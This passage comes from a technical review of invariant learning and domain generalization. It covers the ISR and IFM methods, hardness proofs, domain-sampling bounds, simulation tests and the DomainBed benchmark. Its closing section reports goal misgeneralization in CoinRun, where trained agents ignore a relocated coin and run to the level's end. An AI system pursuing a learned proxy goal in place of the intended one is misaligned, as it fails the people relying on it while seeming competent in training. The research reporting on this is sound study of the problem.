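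The proof translates a logic puzzle into covariance matrices. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to make each letter true or false so that every clause holds. A clause with three different letters can be satisfied in seven ways. Gu and colleagues create one variable for each of these ways, plus one extra variable, and then define two environments.

- In the first, all variables are uncorrelated, and the coefficients are 1 whichever set the learner chooses.
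- In the second, two options covary if they conflict, either because they belong to the same clause or because they give a letter opposite values. The coefficients are all 1 again only if the set contains the extra variable and exactly one option per clause, with no conflicts.

An invariant set therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A puzzle with 50 clauses becomes a problem with 351 variables and about 10⁴² ways to pick one option per clause.

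The learner in this problem already has the exact covariances, so more data can't help. The problem remains hard even when there is at most one invariant set, so the difficulty doesn't come from choosing among many. Gu and colleagues also show that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a close approximation to an invariant predictor.

ISR-Cov also works from two covariance matrices, but it needs only eigenvectors, which are quick to compute, because it assumes much more about how the features covary. Gu and colleagues require only that the right variables keep the same linear relation to the outcome. They report that their problem stays NP-hard even if those variables also keep the same covariance, as ISR-Cov requires, so ISR-Cov's speed must also depend on its other assumptions.

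The problem becomes easy if the right variables are uncorrelated with each other in every environment, because the learner can then test variables one at a time. In one of the paper's examples, Y is 2X_1 + X_2 plus noise, and X_3 is an effect of Y whose strength changes. When each variable is used alone, the coefficients of X_1 and X_2 are 2 and 1 in both environments, but the coefficient of X_3 falls from 2.58 to 1.92, so the learner drops X_3. This test can fail when causes are correlated. If X_1 and X_2 have a correlation of 0 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, the coefficient of X_1 alone rises from 2 to 2.5, and the learner would drop X_1 even though it is a cause of Y.

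Gu and colleagues build a more general method on this idea, with a setting that trades computing time against the strength of the assumptions. Their hardness result concerns the worst case, and covariances from real hospitals may not resemble those that encode a logic puzzle.

### Sampling domains at random

A learner may not need to find the invariant features. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, suppose that domains are drawn at random from a large population, such as all the hospitals in a country. The learner sees E domains and aims to pick one classifier from a given class H that has an error of at most τ in all but a small share of the population.

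The only assumption about how the hospitals are related is that some classifier in H has an error somewhat below τ in all of them. This classifier needn't be the best one for any hospital. The data don't have to be Gaussian or linearly mixed, and no feature has to be invariant.

The number of hospitals needed depends on the *domain shattering dimension*. Take a set of domains and divide it into two groups in any way, including ways that leave one group empty. H shatters the set, at threshold τ and with margin α, if for every such division some classifier in H has

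- an error below τ − α in every domain of the first group, and
- an error above τ in every domain of the second.

The domain shattering dimension is the size of the largest set of domains that H shatters. To shatter three hospitals, H needs a classifier for each of the eight patterns of success and failure, so a classifier in H that works at two of them may succeed or fail at the third. A class of 1,000 classifiers can shatter at most nine domains, since ten would require 1,024.

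Dwork and colleagues relate this to the VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity. It is the largest number of data points that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is d_VC, the domain shattering dimension is at most of the order of

d_VC·log(1/α),

and some classes reach this limit. For example, classifiers that compare a single measurement with a cutoff have a VC dimension of 1. For suitable domains, they can shatter at least four with a margin of 0.01 and at least seven with a margin of 0.001.

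Linear classifiers on d-dimensional data have a VC dimension of d + 1. For a fixed margin, the bound therefore grows linearly with d, as ISR-Mean's d_s + 1 does with d_s, but d also includes the invariant dimensions. The much lower counts for ISR-Cov and IFM depend on assumptions about the shifts that Dwork and colleagues don't make.

The domain shattering dimension can also be small for a complex class if the domains are similar. Suppose the hospitals fall into ten types, and any classifier that does well at one hospital has nearly the same error at other hospitals of the same type. The dimension is then at most ten.

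### The min-max algorithm

Dwork and colleagues use a simple algorithm.

1. In each training domain, collect enough data to estimate the error of every classifier in H to within a small ε. This takes on the order of (d_VC + log(E/δ))/ε² examples per domain, where δ is the allowed probability of failure.
2. For each classifier, find its highest estimated error in any training domain.
3. Choose the classifier for which this highest error is lowest.

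If the domain shattering dimension is g, then with probability at least 1 − δ the share of domains where the chosen classifier has an error above τ is at most of the order of

(g·log²E + log(1/δ))/E.

The proof treats each domain as a single data point that a classifier either passes or fails. Because H contains a classifier that works everywhere, the chosen one must pass in all E training domains. A classifier that fails in a large share of the population is unlikely to do this by luck, and the shattering dimension limits how many patterns of passing and failing the proof must cover. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a shattering dimension of 20 requires about 200 training domains to limit failures to 10% of the population and 2,000 to limit them to 1%. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better in general, although proving the bound may require adding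 a few domains to the population.

ERM on the pooled data lacks this guarantee. Suppose one classifier has 30% error in every domain, while another has no error in half the domains and 50% error in the rest. ERM picks the second, whose average error is 25%, and the min-max algorithm picks the first. The theorem doesn't bound the running time of the search in step 3, so computing time can still be an obstacle.

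### Domains that the sample does not represent

This guarantee covers most domains in the population, but not a domain that an adversary picks. Suppose H contains only the two classifiers from the earlier ISR-Mean example, and 5% of hospitals have reversed spurious means. The invariant classifier is 84% accurate everywhere. The other also uses spurious features, and its accuracy is 96% in training but 28% where the spurious means reverse. A random sample of ten hospitals has a 60% chance of including no reversed hospital, and the min-max algorithm then picks the classifier that uses spurious features. With 100 hospitals, that chance falls to 0.6%. A single reversed hospital in the sample makes the algorithm pick the invariant classifier.

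If no hospital in the population has reversed means, the algorithm will keep using the spurious features, which is the right choice for that population. But the hospitals that supply training data are rarely a random sample of those that will use the model. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) considers models trained at large, data-rich hospitals for use in rural ones, and lets an adversary choose both the training domains and the new domain.

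No algorithm can then guarantee a low error, because the training domains could all be identical and the new one completely different. The paper instead sets a goal relative to the classifiers in H that have an error of at most β in every training domain. The learner must do nearly as well in the new domain as whichever of these classifiers does worst there. With β = 20% and no reversed hospital in training, both classifiers in the example qualify. The worse one has an error of 72% at a reversed hospital, so a learner with the same error there would meet the goal. With one reversed hospital in training, only the invariant classifier qualifies, and the highest error that meets the goal falls to about 16%.

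For fixed error levels and ignoring logarithmic factors, the goal requires about E·d_VC labeled examples in total in the worst case. If the learner only has to match classifiers that succeed in 99% of the training domains, about 100·d_VC examples are enough, however many domains there are, because it can collect data from a random subset of the domains. But this is a larger set of classifiers, and its worst member may do worse in the new domain. The same idea reduces the number of labeled examples when domains are drawn at random from a population, though the number of domains must still grow with the domain shattering dimension. Labeled examples from the rural hospital itself wouldn't reduce the number of examples needed in the worst case until there were nearly enough of them to train a classifier without the other hospitals.

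## Simulations that satisfy the assumptions

A method proved to work with unlimited data and perfect optimization may still fail with finite data and an imperfect optimizer, even when the data follow the assumed model exactly. Simulations can test for this, but they can't show whether real environments follow the model, because whoever designs a simulation decides how its environments differ.

### The linear unit tests

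*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) introduced three small problems that have become a common test of invariant learning. Each problem has five invariant features, five spurious features and, by default, three environments with 10,000 examples each.

- Example 1 is a regression. The invariant features cause the outcome, and the spurious features are its effects.
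- Example 2 imitates the cows and camels. The animal determines the label exactly, but its features are 100 times smaller than those of the background, which fits the animal in 95% to 99% of cases.
- Example 3 is the linear Gaussian model, with new random spurious means in each environment.

Each problem also has a scrambled version, in which a random rotation mixes the features. In the test data, the spurious features are shuffled across examples, so they carry no information about the label. This is a milder test than reversing the spurious means, because a classifier that relies entirely on those features is wrong half the time instead of nearly always. An "oracle" trained on shuffled data provides the lowest error a method could be expected to reach. Aubin and colleagues chose each method's settings using held-out data from the training environments, as a real user would have to, and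 repeated the process 50 times.

With three environments, ERM and the relaxed form of IRM had error rates of 40% to 50% on Examples 2 and 3, while the oracle made almost no errors. IRM did much better on Example 1, where its mean squared error in the second environment was 11.98, compared with 14.25 for ERM and 11.27 for the oracle. Three environments were nearly enough for the five spurious features in that example, so the requirement of more than d_s environments does not apply to every kind of data.

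### ISR at its predicted counts

Example 3 suits ISR-Mean because six random means in five dimensions are affinely independent with probability one. The invariant features have class means of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the lowest possible error is 1.3%. The spurious means are about ten times larger.

With three environments, the averages leave three spurious dimensions undetected. The most informative direction among them typically has a class mean about 10 standard deviations from zero, compared with 2.2 for the best combination of invariant features. A method that can't rule out this direction will rely on it almost entirely and do little better than guessing at test time. Five environments leave one spurious direction undetected, with a class mean still typically about 3 standard deviations from zero, and six leave none.

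Wang and colleagues ran the test with 2 to 10 environments and 50 random seeds. ISR-Mean matched the oracle with more than five environments, on both the plain and the scrambled version. IRM was less reliable with that many environments. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) ran the unit tests separately in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, and IRM's average error with six environments was 14%, with a standard deviation of 18 points. That spread suggests that IRM found the invariant features in some runs and missed them badly in others.

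ISR-Cov needs a modified version of Example 3, so Wang and colleagues drew a new standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.3 for each environment's spurious features and kept the standard deviation of the invariant features at 0.1. ISR-Cov then matched the oracle with just two environments, while the other methods' results barely changed.

These conditions are favorable because the variance changes by the same amount in all five spurious directions, typically by about 20 times the sampling error. The simulations also appear to give ISR the correct number of spurious dimensions. The results confirm both theorems with finite samples, but they provide little evidence about small or uneven changes in variance.

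### Why the cow and camel test is easier than it looks

Both versions of ISR also matched the oracle on Example 2 with only a few environments, although ERM and IRM had failed on it. However, the example doesn't test the d_s + 1 count.

The environments in Example 2 differ in how often each animal stands on its usual background. If cows stand on grass with probability p, the average background of the cow class is 2p − 1 times a fixed vector. Changing p moves this average along a line, so two environments are enough to reveal the only direction that matters. The other four spurious directions contain only noise, and leaving them in does no harm. This is a structured shift with one hidden factor, and the test data add no other hidden factors.

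The comparison with other methods may also be slightly unfair. Wang and colleagues list the animal features at twice their original scale, but copy the results for ERM and IRM from Aubin and colleagues. If the listed scale is the one they used, ISR was tested on an easier problem than the methods it beat.

### More classes and continuous outcomes

Wang and colleagues built a version of Example 3 with two to seven classes. With k classes, ISR-Multiclass matched the oracle at roughly the predicted ⌈5/k⌉ + 1 environments, which is three environments for three classes and two for five or more classes. ISR-Mean and ERM had higher errors when there were many classes and few environments. The class means were drawn independently at random, which is the favorable case described earlier.

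The regression simulation has five invariant features and between three and six spurious ones. ISR-Regression reached the oracle's error at about d_s + 1 environments, and with fewer it still did better than ERM and IRM. IRM did worse than ERM. With five or six spurious features, ISR-Regression didn't always match the oracle exactly at the predicted number of environments, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the larger scale and noise of the spurious features. Having six spurious features also violates their assumption that d_s is at most d_c, though they note that the method doesn't need this assumption.

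ERM with unlimited data would find the same predictor in this model, so its larger errors here aren't evidence that it needs more environments.

### Feature matching on Gaussian data

Chen and colleagues tested IFM on data with 3 invariant and 32 spurious features, using 3 to 15 training environments with 1,000 examples each. The spurious covariances contained only the random part, G_eG_eᵀ. Each training environment had a matching test environment with reversed spurious means. A classifier that uses only the invariant features can reach 96% accuracy on this data.

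IFM had the highest test accuracy for the same number of environments, and both IFM and CORAL needed far fewer environments than ERM or IRM. This is a more demanding check on finite samples than the one for ISR-Cov, because the variance of a spurious feature typically differs between environments by only about four times the sampling error. IFM evidently also works when the theorem's algorithm is only roughly followed. The simulation trained layers of fixed width, with penalties for mismatched covariances and for directions that weren't perpendicular, instead of searching for the largest matching set.

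However, the experiment doesn't test whether the number of environments IFM needs grows logarithmically with the number of spurious features, because Chen and colleagues kept the number of spurious features at 32. They also used fewer than 32 environments throughout, a range where IRM can fail according to their own theorem, so the results don't show how many environments IRM would need to match IFM.

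The error bars also reflect only the variation between training runs, because Chen and colleagues generated the data once and repeated the training with five random seeds. For a claim about how many environments are enough, the random draw of environments is probably the larger source of variation.

### Noised MNIST

The second experiment uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues divided its 60,000 training images into 12 environments and added a row of 28 noise pixels to each image. In training, the average of this noise depends on the digit in the same way in every environment, but its covariance differs between environments. In the test, the noise is unrelated to the digit. Methods that compare covariances can therefore detect the differences between environments, but ISR-Mean cannot.

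Chen and colleagues tested variants of CORAL here instead of IFM itself, because they expected IFM's separate matching stage to miss the features that identify a digit. The usual form of CORAL matches only at the last layer. The other variants match at every layer, using either a separate group of environments for each layer or all 12 environments at every layer. The table gives test accuracy for two networks with three layers.

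| Method | Layer widths 128, 50, 24 | Layer widths 24, 24, 24 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.0% | 62.1% |
| IRM | 56.1% | 62.3% |
| Matching at the last layer | 65.2% | 67.2% |
| Matching at every layer, separate groups | 75.5% | 70.6% |
| Matching at every layer, all environments | 77.9% | 70.4% |

Matching at every layer adds 10 to 13 points when each layer is narrower than the one before, but only about 3 when the layers are equally wide. The network with three equal layers gained almost nothing over a network with a single layer of width 24, which reached 69.1%. This supports reducing the dimension in stages.

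The simulation doesn't support the other half of the theory, which is the use of fresh environments for each layer. The best variant uses the same environments at every layer, which violates the proof's assumptions. With 12 environments and 28 noise pixels, misleading directions can match in all 12, but they did no visible harm. Using a separate group of environments for each layer leaves less data per layer, so the comparison doesn't show that fresh environments are useless in general.

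Chen and colleagues also chose the learning rate and the strength of each penalty by test accuracy. With about 6,000 test images, picking the luckiest of a dozen or so settings would add roughly one point, far too little to explain the 22-point gap between ERM and the best variant. More seriously, a real user has no labeled data from the test environments and so couldn't choose the penalties this way. Settings chosen on the training environments might do much worse, because the noise pixels help there.

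### Changing one factor at a time

Zhou and colleagues ran simulations to check the role of diversity. Their default setup has 4 environments and 20 features, 4 of which are invariant. The learner picks as many features as there are invariant ones, and its score is the fraction of its picks that are invariant. Each row of the table changes one factor, with results averaged over 10 seeds.

| What changes | Score before | Score after |
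|---|---|---|
| Separation γ from 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Examples from 200 to 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Invariant features from 8 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Picking 4 of 20 features at random would give an average score of 0.20, so with γ at 0.1 the learner did no better than chance. With γ at 0.6 it made no mistakes. The gain from having fewer invariant features is larger than it looks, because random picks would score 0.40 with eight such features and 0.15 with three.

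The simulation uses four environments, far fewer than the 17 that the paper's full-rank condition requires for 16 spurious dimensions. The learner could still succeed because the features weren't mixed. It only had to identify which individual features changed, and two environments can be enough for that, however many features there are. The simulation is good evidence that diversity matters when choosing among observed features, but it doesn't test how many environments are needed to recover a subspace from mixed data.

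Zhou and colleagues also report that an exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method to reach the same score. With 4 invariant features among 20, there are only 4,845 sets to search, which any computer can do. Zhou and colleagues say that these data don't implement their hardness construction, so the gap shows a weakness of particular fast methods and leaves open whether a better one exists.

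### Tests that break an assumption

Researchers tend to test a method on problems that fit its theory. Wang and colleagues used Examples 2 and 3 but replaced Example 1 with their own regression problem. In Example 1, every feature has mean zero in every environment, so ISR-Regression would have nothing to compare. The variance of the invariant features also changes. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) also leaves Example 1 out of its tests, because the relation between the invariant features and the outcome changes there. Such choices are reasonable for checking a theorem, but the resulting tests don't show how quickly a method fails once an assumption is wrong.

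Ahuja and colleagues added a penalty that favors features with low entropy, using variance as a stand-in for entropy. On Example 2 with three environments, the penalty reduced ERM's error from 42% to zero because the animal features in that example happen to be tiny. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) then introduced a related problem in which the spurious features have the lower entropy, and the same method was wrong half the time. The paper's own method solved the new problem, but it needs a person to label artificially altered examples.

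In *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, Xiao and Madhyastha (2021) found that small changes to the best regressor can make the relaxed version of IRM unstable, and sometimes worse than ERM in new environments.

Comparable tests of ISR and IFM by other groups are hard to find, though the most useful ones would be easy to write. A test of ISR-Cov could let the variance of the invariant features drift slightly, or change only three of the five spurious variances. The earlier worked examples suggest that either change could make ISR-Cov keep a spurious direction. A test of IFM could confine the random part of the covariance to a few directions.

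## Tests on pretrained features and standard benchmarks

ISR is of little use on raw photographs, because a change of background doesn't move the pixels along a few fixed directions. The features inside a trained neural network may fit the linear model better. Wang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 network, in which the earlier layers turn each image into 2,048 numbers and the last layer is a linear classifier. They kept the earlier layers and replaced only the last one.

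### Replacing the last layer

The procedure has four steps.

1. Train the network as usual, and stop where its worst-group accuracy on validation data is highest.
2. Compute the features of the training examples, and use PCA to drop directions in which they hardly vary.
3. Find the spurious directions with ISR-Mean or ISR-Cov, and shrink the features along them.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the result and use it as the new last layer. In some cases, adapting the old last layer worked as well.

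Wang and colleagues tested this on three datasets, each with two environments. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the environments are water and land backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and the environments are men and women. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,000 faces. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. The environments are sentences with and without words such as "never", which are common in contradictions.

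A group is the set of examples with one label in one environment, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Besides ERM, Wang and colleagues started from two training methods that use group labels. Reweighting gives examples from rare groups more weight, and GroupDRO continually shifts weight to whichever group has the highest loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten training runs.

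| Dataset | Training method | Original last layer | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| | Reweighting | 87.7% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| | GroupDRO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | ERM | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| | Reweighting | 84.4% | 90.1% | 88.8% |
| | GroupDRO | 88.2% | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| | Reweighting | 64.7% | 67.9% | 66.3% |
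| | GroupDRO | 78.4% | 79.0% | 78.9% |

Applied after ERM, ISR-Cov closes between two thirds and four fifths of the gap between ERM and GroupDRO without retraining the network. But on all three datasets, GroupDRO alone does better with the same labels than ERM followed by either version of ISR. Applied after GroupDRO, ISR adds two to three points on CelebA and changes the other results by about half a point or less. Wang and colleagues write that ISR improves worst-group accuracy in every case, but ISR-Mean slightly lowers it for GroupDRO on Waterbirds.

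The ISR paper also reports that average accuracy stays about the same, which is true for most of the table but not for the largest gain. On CelebA, ISR-Cov raises ERM's worst-group accuracy by 33 points but lowers its average accuracy from 95.1% to 90.1%. This is worthwhile only if the user cares a lot about accuracy on blond men, who are less than 1% of the training data.

### What the gains say about the theorems

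ISR-Mean can find only one spurious direction from two environments, so Wang and colleagues set d_s to 1. Two environments are then enough for the theorem, but only if the network represents the background in a single direction of its 2,048-dimensional feature space. ISR-Cov can remove more directions, and Wang and colleagues tune how many. ISR-Cov's larger gains after ERM training suggest that the background takes up more than one direction, though tuning may also have helped.

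The environments also differ in kind from those in the theorems. In the linear Gaussian model, a spurious feature predicts the label within each environment, and class frequencies are the same in every environment. In Waterbirds, every image in the water environment has a water background, so the background carries no information about the label there. The background misleads the network only because waterbirds are much more common in one environment than in the other.

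The test set also contains no new environment, since its images have the same two kinds of background in different proportions. Somebody had to label those backgrounds, so they already suspected the background was a problem. The theorems are interesting mainly because they cover spurious features that nobody has identified. These experiments show that ISR can suppress a known nuisance in a network's features, which is useful but much easier.

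### Retraining on balanced data

A simpler repair, which uses similar information, is to retrain only the last layer on balanced validation data. Kirichenko and colleagues showed in 2022 that this matches or beats methods such as GroupDRO, as Wang and colleagues report in their 2023 paper. In balanced data all groups are equally common, so the background no longer predicts the label. The method involves no search for spurious directions and no theorem about the number of environments. Its success implies that a network trained by ERM has often already learned the shape of the bird, and that the problem is mostly how the last layer weighs shape against background.

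Wang and colleagues didn't compare ISR with this method directly, but one of their experiments comes close. They took a CLIP network (ViT-B/32) and trained only a linear classifier on its features for Waterbirds. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| How the last layer was trained | No ISR | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.0% | 71.8% | 55.8% |
| Reweighting | 82.5% | 85.1% | 83.3% |

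Reweighting has much the same effect as balancing the data. Reweighting alone adds almost 30 points, compared with 19 for ISR-Mean. Combining the two works best, but ISR-Mean adds less than three points once the groups are balanced. So if every example has a group label, balancing is the first thing to try.

The first row shows that removing a direction has its own effect. Fitting a new last layer to the same unbalanced data leaves worst-group accuracy at 53%, so refitting alone can't explain ISR-Mean's gain.

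The two ISR methods rank in the opposite order from the one they had with ResNet-50. This may be because changing the background shifts the averages of CLIP's features but hardly changes their spread, and ISR-Cov can't handle that case. A user who knew only the theorems would probably have picked ISR-Cov, since it needs fewer environments, and would have gained three points instead of 19.

ISR may have a clearer advantage when few examples have environment labels. Wang and colleagues hid most of the labels in Waterbirds and applied ISR to the networks trained by ERM. With 10% of the labels, ISR-Mean reached 73.4%, keeping about four fifths of the gain it made with all of them. With half of the labels, ISR-Cov reached 80.9%. The ISR-Mean result is impressive because a random tenth of the data contains only about six waterbirds on land, though estimating an average takes far fewer examples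 than estimating a covariance matrix. However, the experiment reused settings chosen for the fully labeled data and used group labels in the validation data to decide when to stop training, so someone who really had few labels might do worse.

### Ten digits in ten colors

The number of environments is less of an obstacle in a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, where each digit usually has its own color in training and colors are random at test time. Wang and colleagues treated each color as an environment and applied ISR-Multiclass to the last layer of networks trained in four ways. Two of these, IB-ERM and IB-IRM, add the variance penalty of Ahuja and colleagues.

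| Training method | Average accuracy | With ISR | Ten worst groups | With ISR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.2% | 78.5% | 2.4% | 39.6% |
| IB-ERM | 70.6% | 81.4% | 10.1% | 42.6% |
| IRM | 73.9% | 82.0% | 25.7% | 45.4% |
| IB-IRM | 77.8% | 83.0% | 32.1% | 49.2% |

A network trained on data without the misleading colors reaches 99.0%, 16 points above the best combination. Color may affect the features nonlinearly, or the networks may never have learned the shapes well because color was so reliable in training. ISR can't restore information that the earlier layers discarded. A shortage of environments probably doesn't explain the gap, because ten classes and ten environments give up to 90 directions, and nine are enough to cover all ten colors if each color shifts the features of every digit in the same way. The four methods start 20 points apart and end within five points of each other,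 which also suggests that something other than the choice of spurious directions limits accuracy. Errors in the estimated averages may contribute too, since some combinations of digit and color are rare in training.

The gains in regression are smaller. One task is to predict how far an item of clothing has been rotated. In training, more rotated items are usually redder. ISR-Regression has a typical error of 0.247, compared with 0.262 for ERM and 0.112 for a model trained without the misleading color. The other task is to predict law students' undergraduate grades from a table of personal data that Wang and colleagues resampled to link grades to gender. For the gender with the worse predictions, ISR-Regression raises the share of variance explained from 0.16 to 0.19, compared with 0.30 for a model trained on the test data.

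Neither task fits the theorem, which requires the invariant features to have the same average in every environment. In the clothing task, Wang and colleagues form environments by grouping images with similar amounts of red. The redder groups also contain more rotated items, so ISR-Regression will treat part of the rotation as spurious. The same problem arises with grades and gender in the other task.

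### DomainBed and the strength of plain ERM

Each dataset so far has one spurious attribute that the researchers knew about. Broader benchmarks collect images from several sources and test on a source that was not in training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) combined seven such datasets in a testbed called DomainBed and trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods under equal conditions. Its ERM baseline beat the best published results on all four datasets where the two were compared, probably because it used a larger network, more data augmentation and careful tuning. None of the other eight methods beat ERM's average by more than one point.

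The results depended on how each method's settings were chosen. This table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets. MMD, like CORAL, penalizes differences between the features of different domains.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | CORAL | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 66.8% |
| Each training domain in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 63.9% | 64.7% |
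| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.1% | 69.4% |

CORAL, the method that the theorem about iterative feature matching was meant to support, beat ERM by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

These averages hide one large difference, on Colored MNIST, where IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings on the test domain. When they used held-out images from the training domains instead, both methods scored about 52%. By their account, Colored MNIST is also the only one of the seven datasets where the domain influences how images relate to labels. In the other six, the domains mostly differ in what the images look like. IRM therefore helped on the one dataset built for its problem, but only with settings that a real user couldn't have found.

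That was in 2020, with networks that are small by current standards. By 2026, scores had risen a lot, but the ranking of methods had changed less. The 2026 conference version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* still describes ERM as often having the highest accuracy on new domains across many popular benchmarks.

Pretraining accounts for much of the rise in scores. On DomainNet, which includes photographs, sketches and paintings, ERM scored 41% in the 2020 comparison. HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Domainnet*, an undated leaderboard, lists methods built on CLIP at 62% to 66%. CLIP was trained on a huge set of web images that probably included many sketches and paintings, so its training data may have covered the "unseen" domain. PromptStyler, the highest-scoring of those methods, is designed to work without images from the training domains,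 so its result can't depend on how many training environments the benchmark supplies.

Spurious features still cause errors in pretrained models. Vision-language models have scored below random guessing on SpuriVerse, which raises the question of whether the broad benchmarks measure this problem at all.

### Accuracy on the line

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the training domains are also more accurate on the new domain, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift can reveal whether a model relies on spurious features. They show that when these conditions hold, the two accuracies should not have a strong positive correlation. A benchmark with accuracy on the line is therefore unsuitable for testing methods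 that remove spurious features. This result disputes the view of some researchers that the pattern is evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

The two classifiers from the ISR-Mean example show why. The one that uses spurious features is more accurate in training than the invariant one, by 96% to 84%, but much less accurate if the means of those features reverse. If a benchmark's test domain only halves those means, the classifier that uses them is 88% accurate, which is still better than the invariant one. Training accuracy then predicts accuracy in the new domain, but the benchmark ranks the two classifiers in the wrong order for anyone worried about a reversal.

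Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do well in any hospital whose X-rays come from treated patients, but will miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

Salaudeen and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, another collection of benchmarks, and found that most show accuracy on the line. They recommend using the few that don't, and suggest building new ones around events that change correlations naturally, such as a pandemic. They also warn against averaging results over datasets. For example, IRM's gain of 12 points on Colored MNIST in DomainBed shrinks to 0.3 points in the average over all seven datasets.

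A high correlation may also hide failures within a single dataset. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test images of common benchmarks for subsets where the correlation doesn't hold. They found coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of the test set, where models with higher accuracy on the training distribution had lower accuracy on the subset. Because the method searches for such subsets, the result doesn't measure how often a real user would encounter a similar mix of images, but it is evidence against the view that harmful correlations are absent from these benchmarks.

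If the domains in DomainBed resemble the changes a user expects, ERM's record there is a good reason to use it. But that record and the failure of other methods to beat it are both weak evidence about reversals.

### Few domains, and similar ones

The small number of domains is another problem. These benchmarks have four to six domains, so holding one out for testing leaves three to five for training. With that many, ISR-Mean could find at most two to four spurious directions. ISR-Multiclass could find up to 14 on PACS, which has seven classes and three training domains. If style differences span hundreds of directions, results on these datasets can't confirm or refute claims about how many environments these methods need.

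An experiment in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) suggests that more domains of the same kind would not help much. It started with the usual Colored MNIST domains, where color and label agree 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. Adding a domain with 70% agreement left accuracy in the worst domain far below the median for all the methods tested. Adding one with 20% agreement instead brought worst-domain accuracy much closer to the median.

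Plain pooling explains much of this apparent support for the theory that diversity matters more than number. When the 10% domain is the test and the 70% domain is added to training, color agrees with the label an average of 80% of the time across the training domains. Shape predicts the label only 75% of the time, so ERM will use color. Adding the 20% domain instead lowers the average agreement to 63%, so shape becomes the better predictor even for a method that ignores environments.

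The Waterbirds gains that Zhou and colleagues reported belong to a comparison on three datasets, which has the same weakness. The table gives worst-group accuracy with low and high diversity:

| Dataset | ERM, low to high | IRM, low to high | IRM's lead over ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 54% to 76% | 61% to 84% | 7 points, then 8 |
| CelebA | 76% to 89% | 82% to 90% | 6 points, then 1 |
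| Waterbirds | 68% to 84% | 74% to 86% | 6 points, then 2 |

On CelebA, as on Waterbirds, Zhou and colleagues weakened the misleading clue without adding environments, by reducing the bias shared by the environments from 0.9 to zero. ERM gained more than either IRM or GroupDRO on both datasets. GroupDRO rose from 85% to 91% on CelebA and from 79% to 87% on Waterbirds.

On Colored MNIST, Zhou and colleagues varied how much the environments differ. In the low-diversity setting, color has the same relation to the label in every environment, so by their own theory no method can tell color from shape. IRM still beat ERM by 7 points, so that lead must come from something else, such as the penalty acting as a general regularizer. The lead was only slightly larger, at 8 points, in the high-diversity setting. There, the rates at which color agrees with the label differed by 80 percentage points, so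 the average rate across two environments of equal size must lie between 40% and 60%. Color is then nearly useless in the pooled data, which would explain why ERM improved as well.

A cleaner test would keep the average agreement fixed while increasing the difference between environments. For example, it could compare two environments at 80% agreement with two at 70% and 90%. ERM would train on the same pooled correlation in both cases, so any extra gain for IRM or ISR would have to come from the difference between environments.

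## Variation that designers build into agent training

Benchmark researchers mostly have to use existing image collections. When an agent learns in a simulator, the designer writes the program that generates its environments and can easily produce thousands of them. The agent can still learn the wrong goal, because those environments may all be alike in the respect that would distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one.

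The best-known example is CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so a raw success rate can mislead. In the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.5%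 for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

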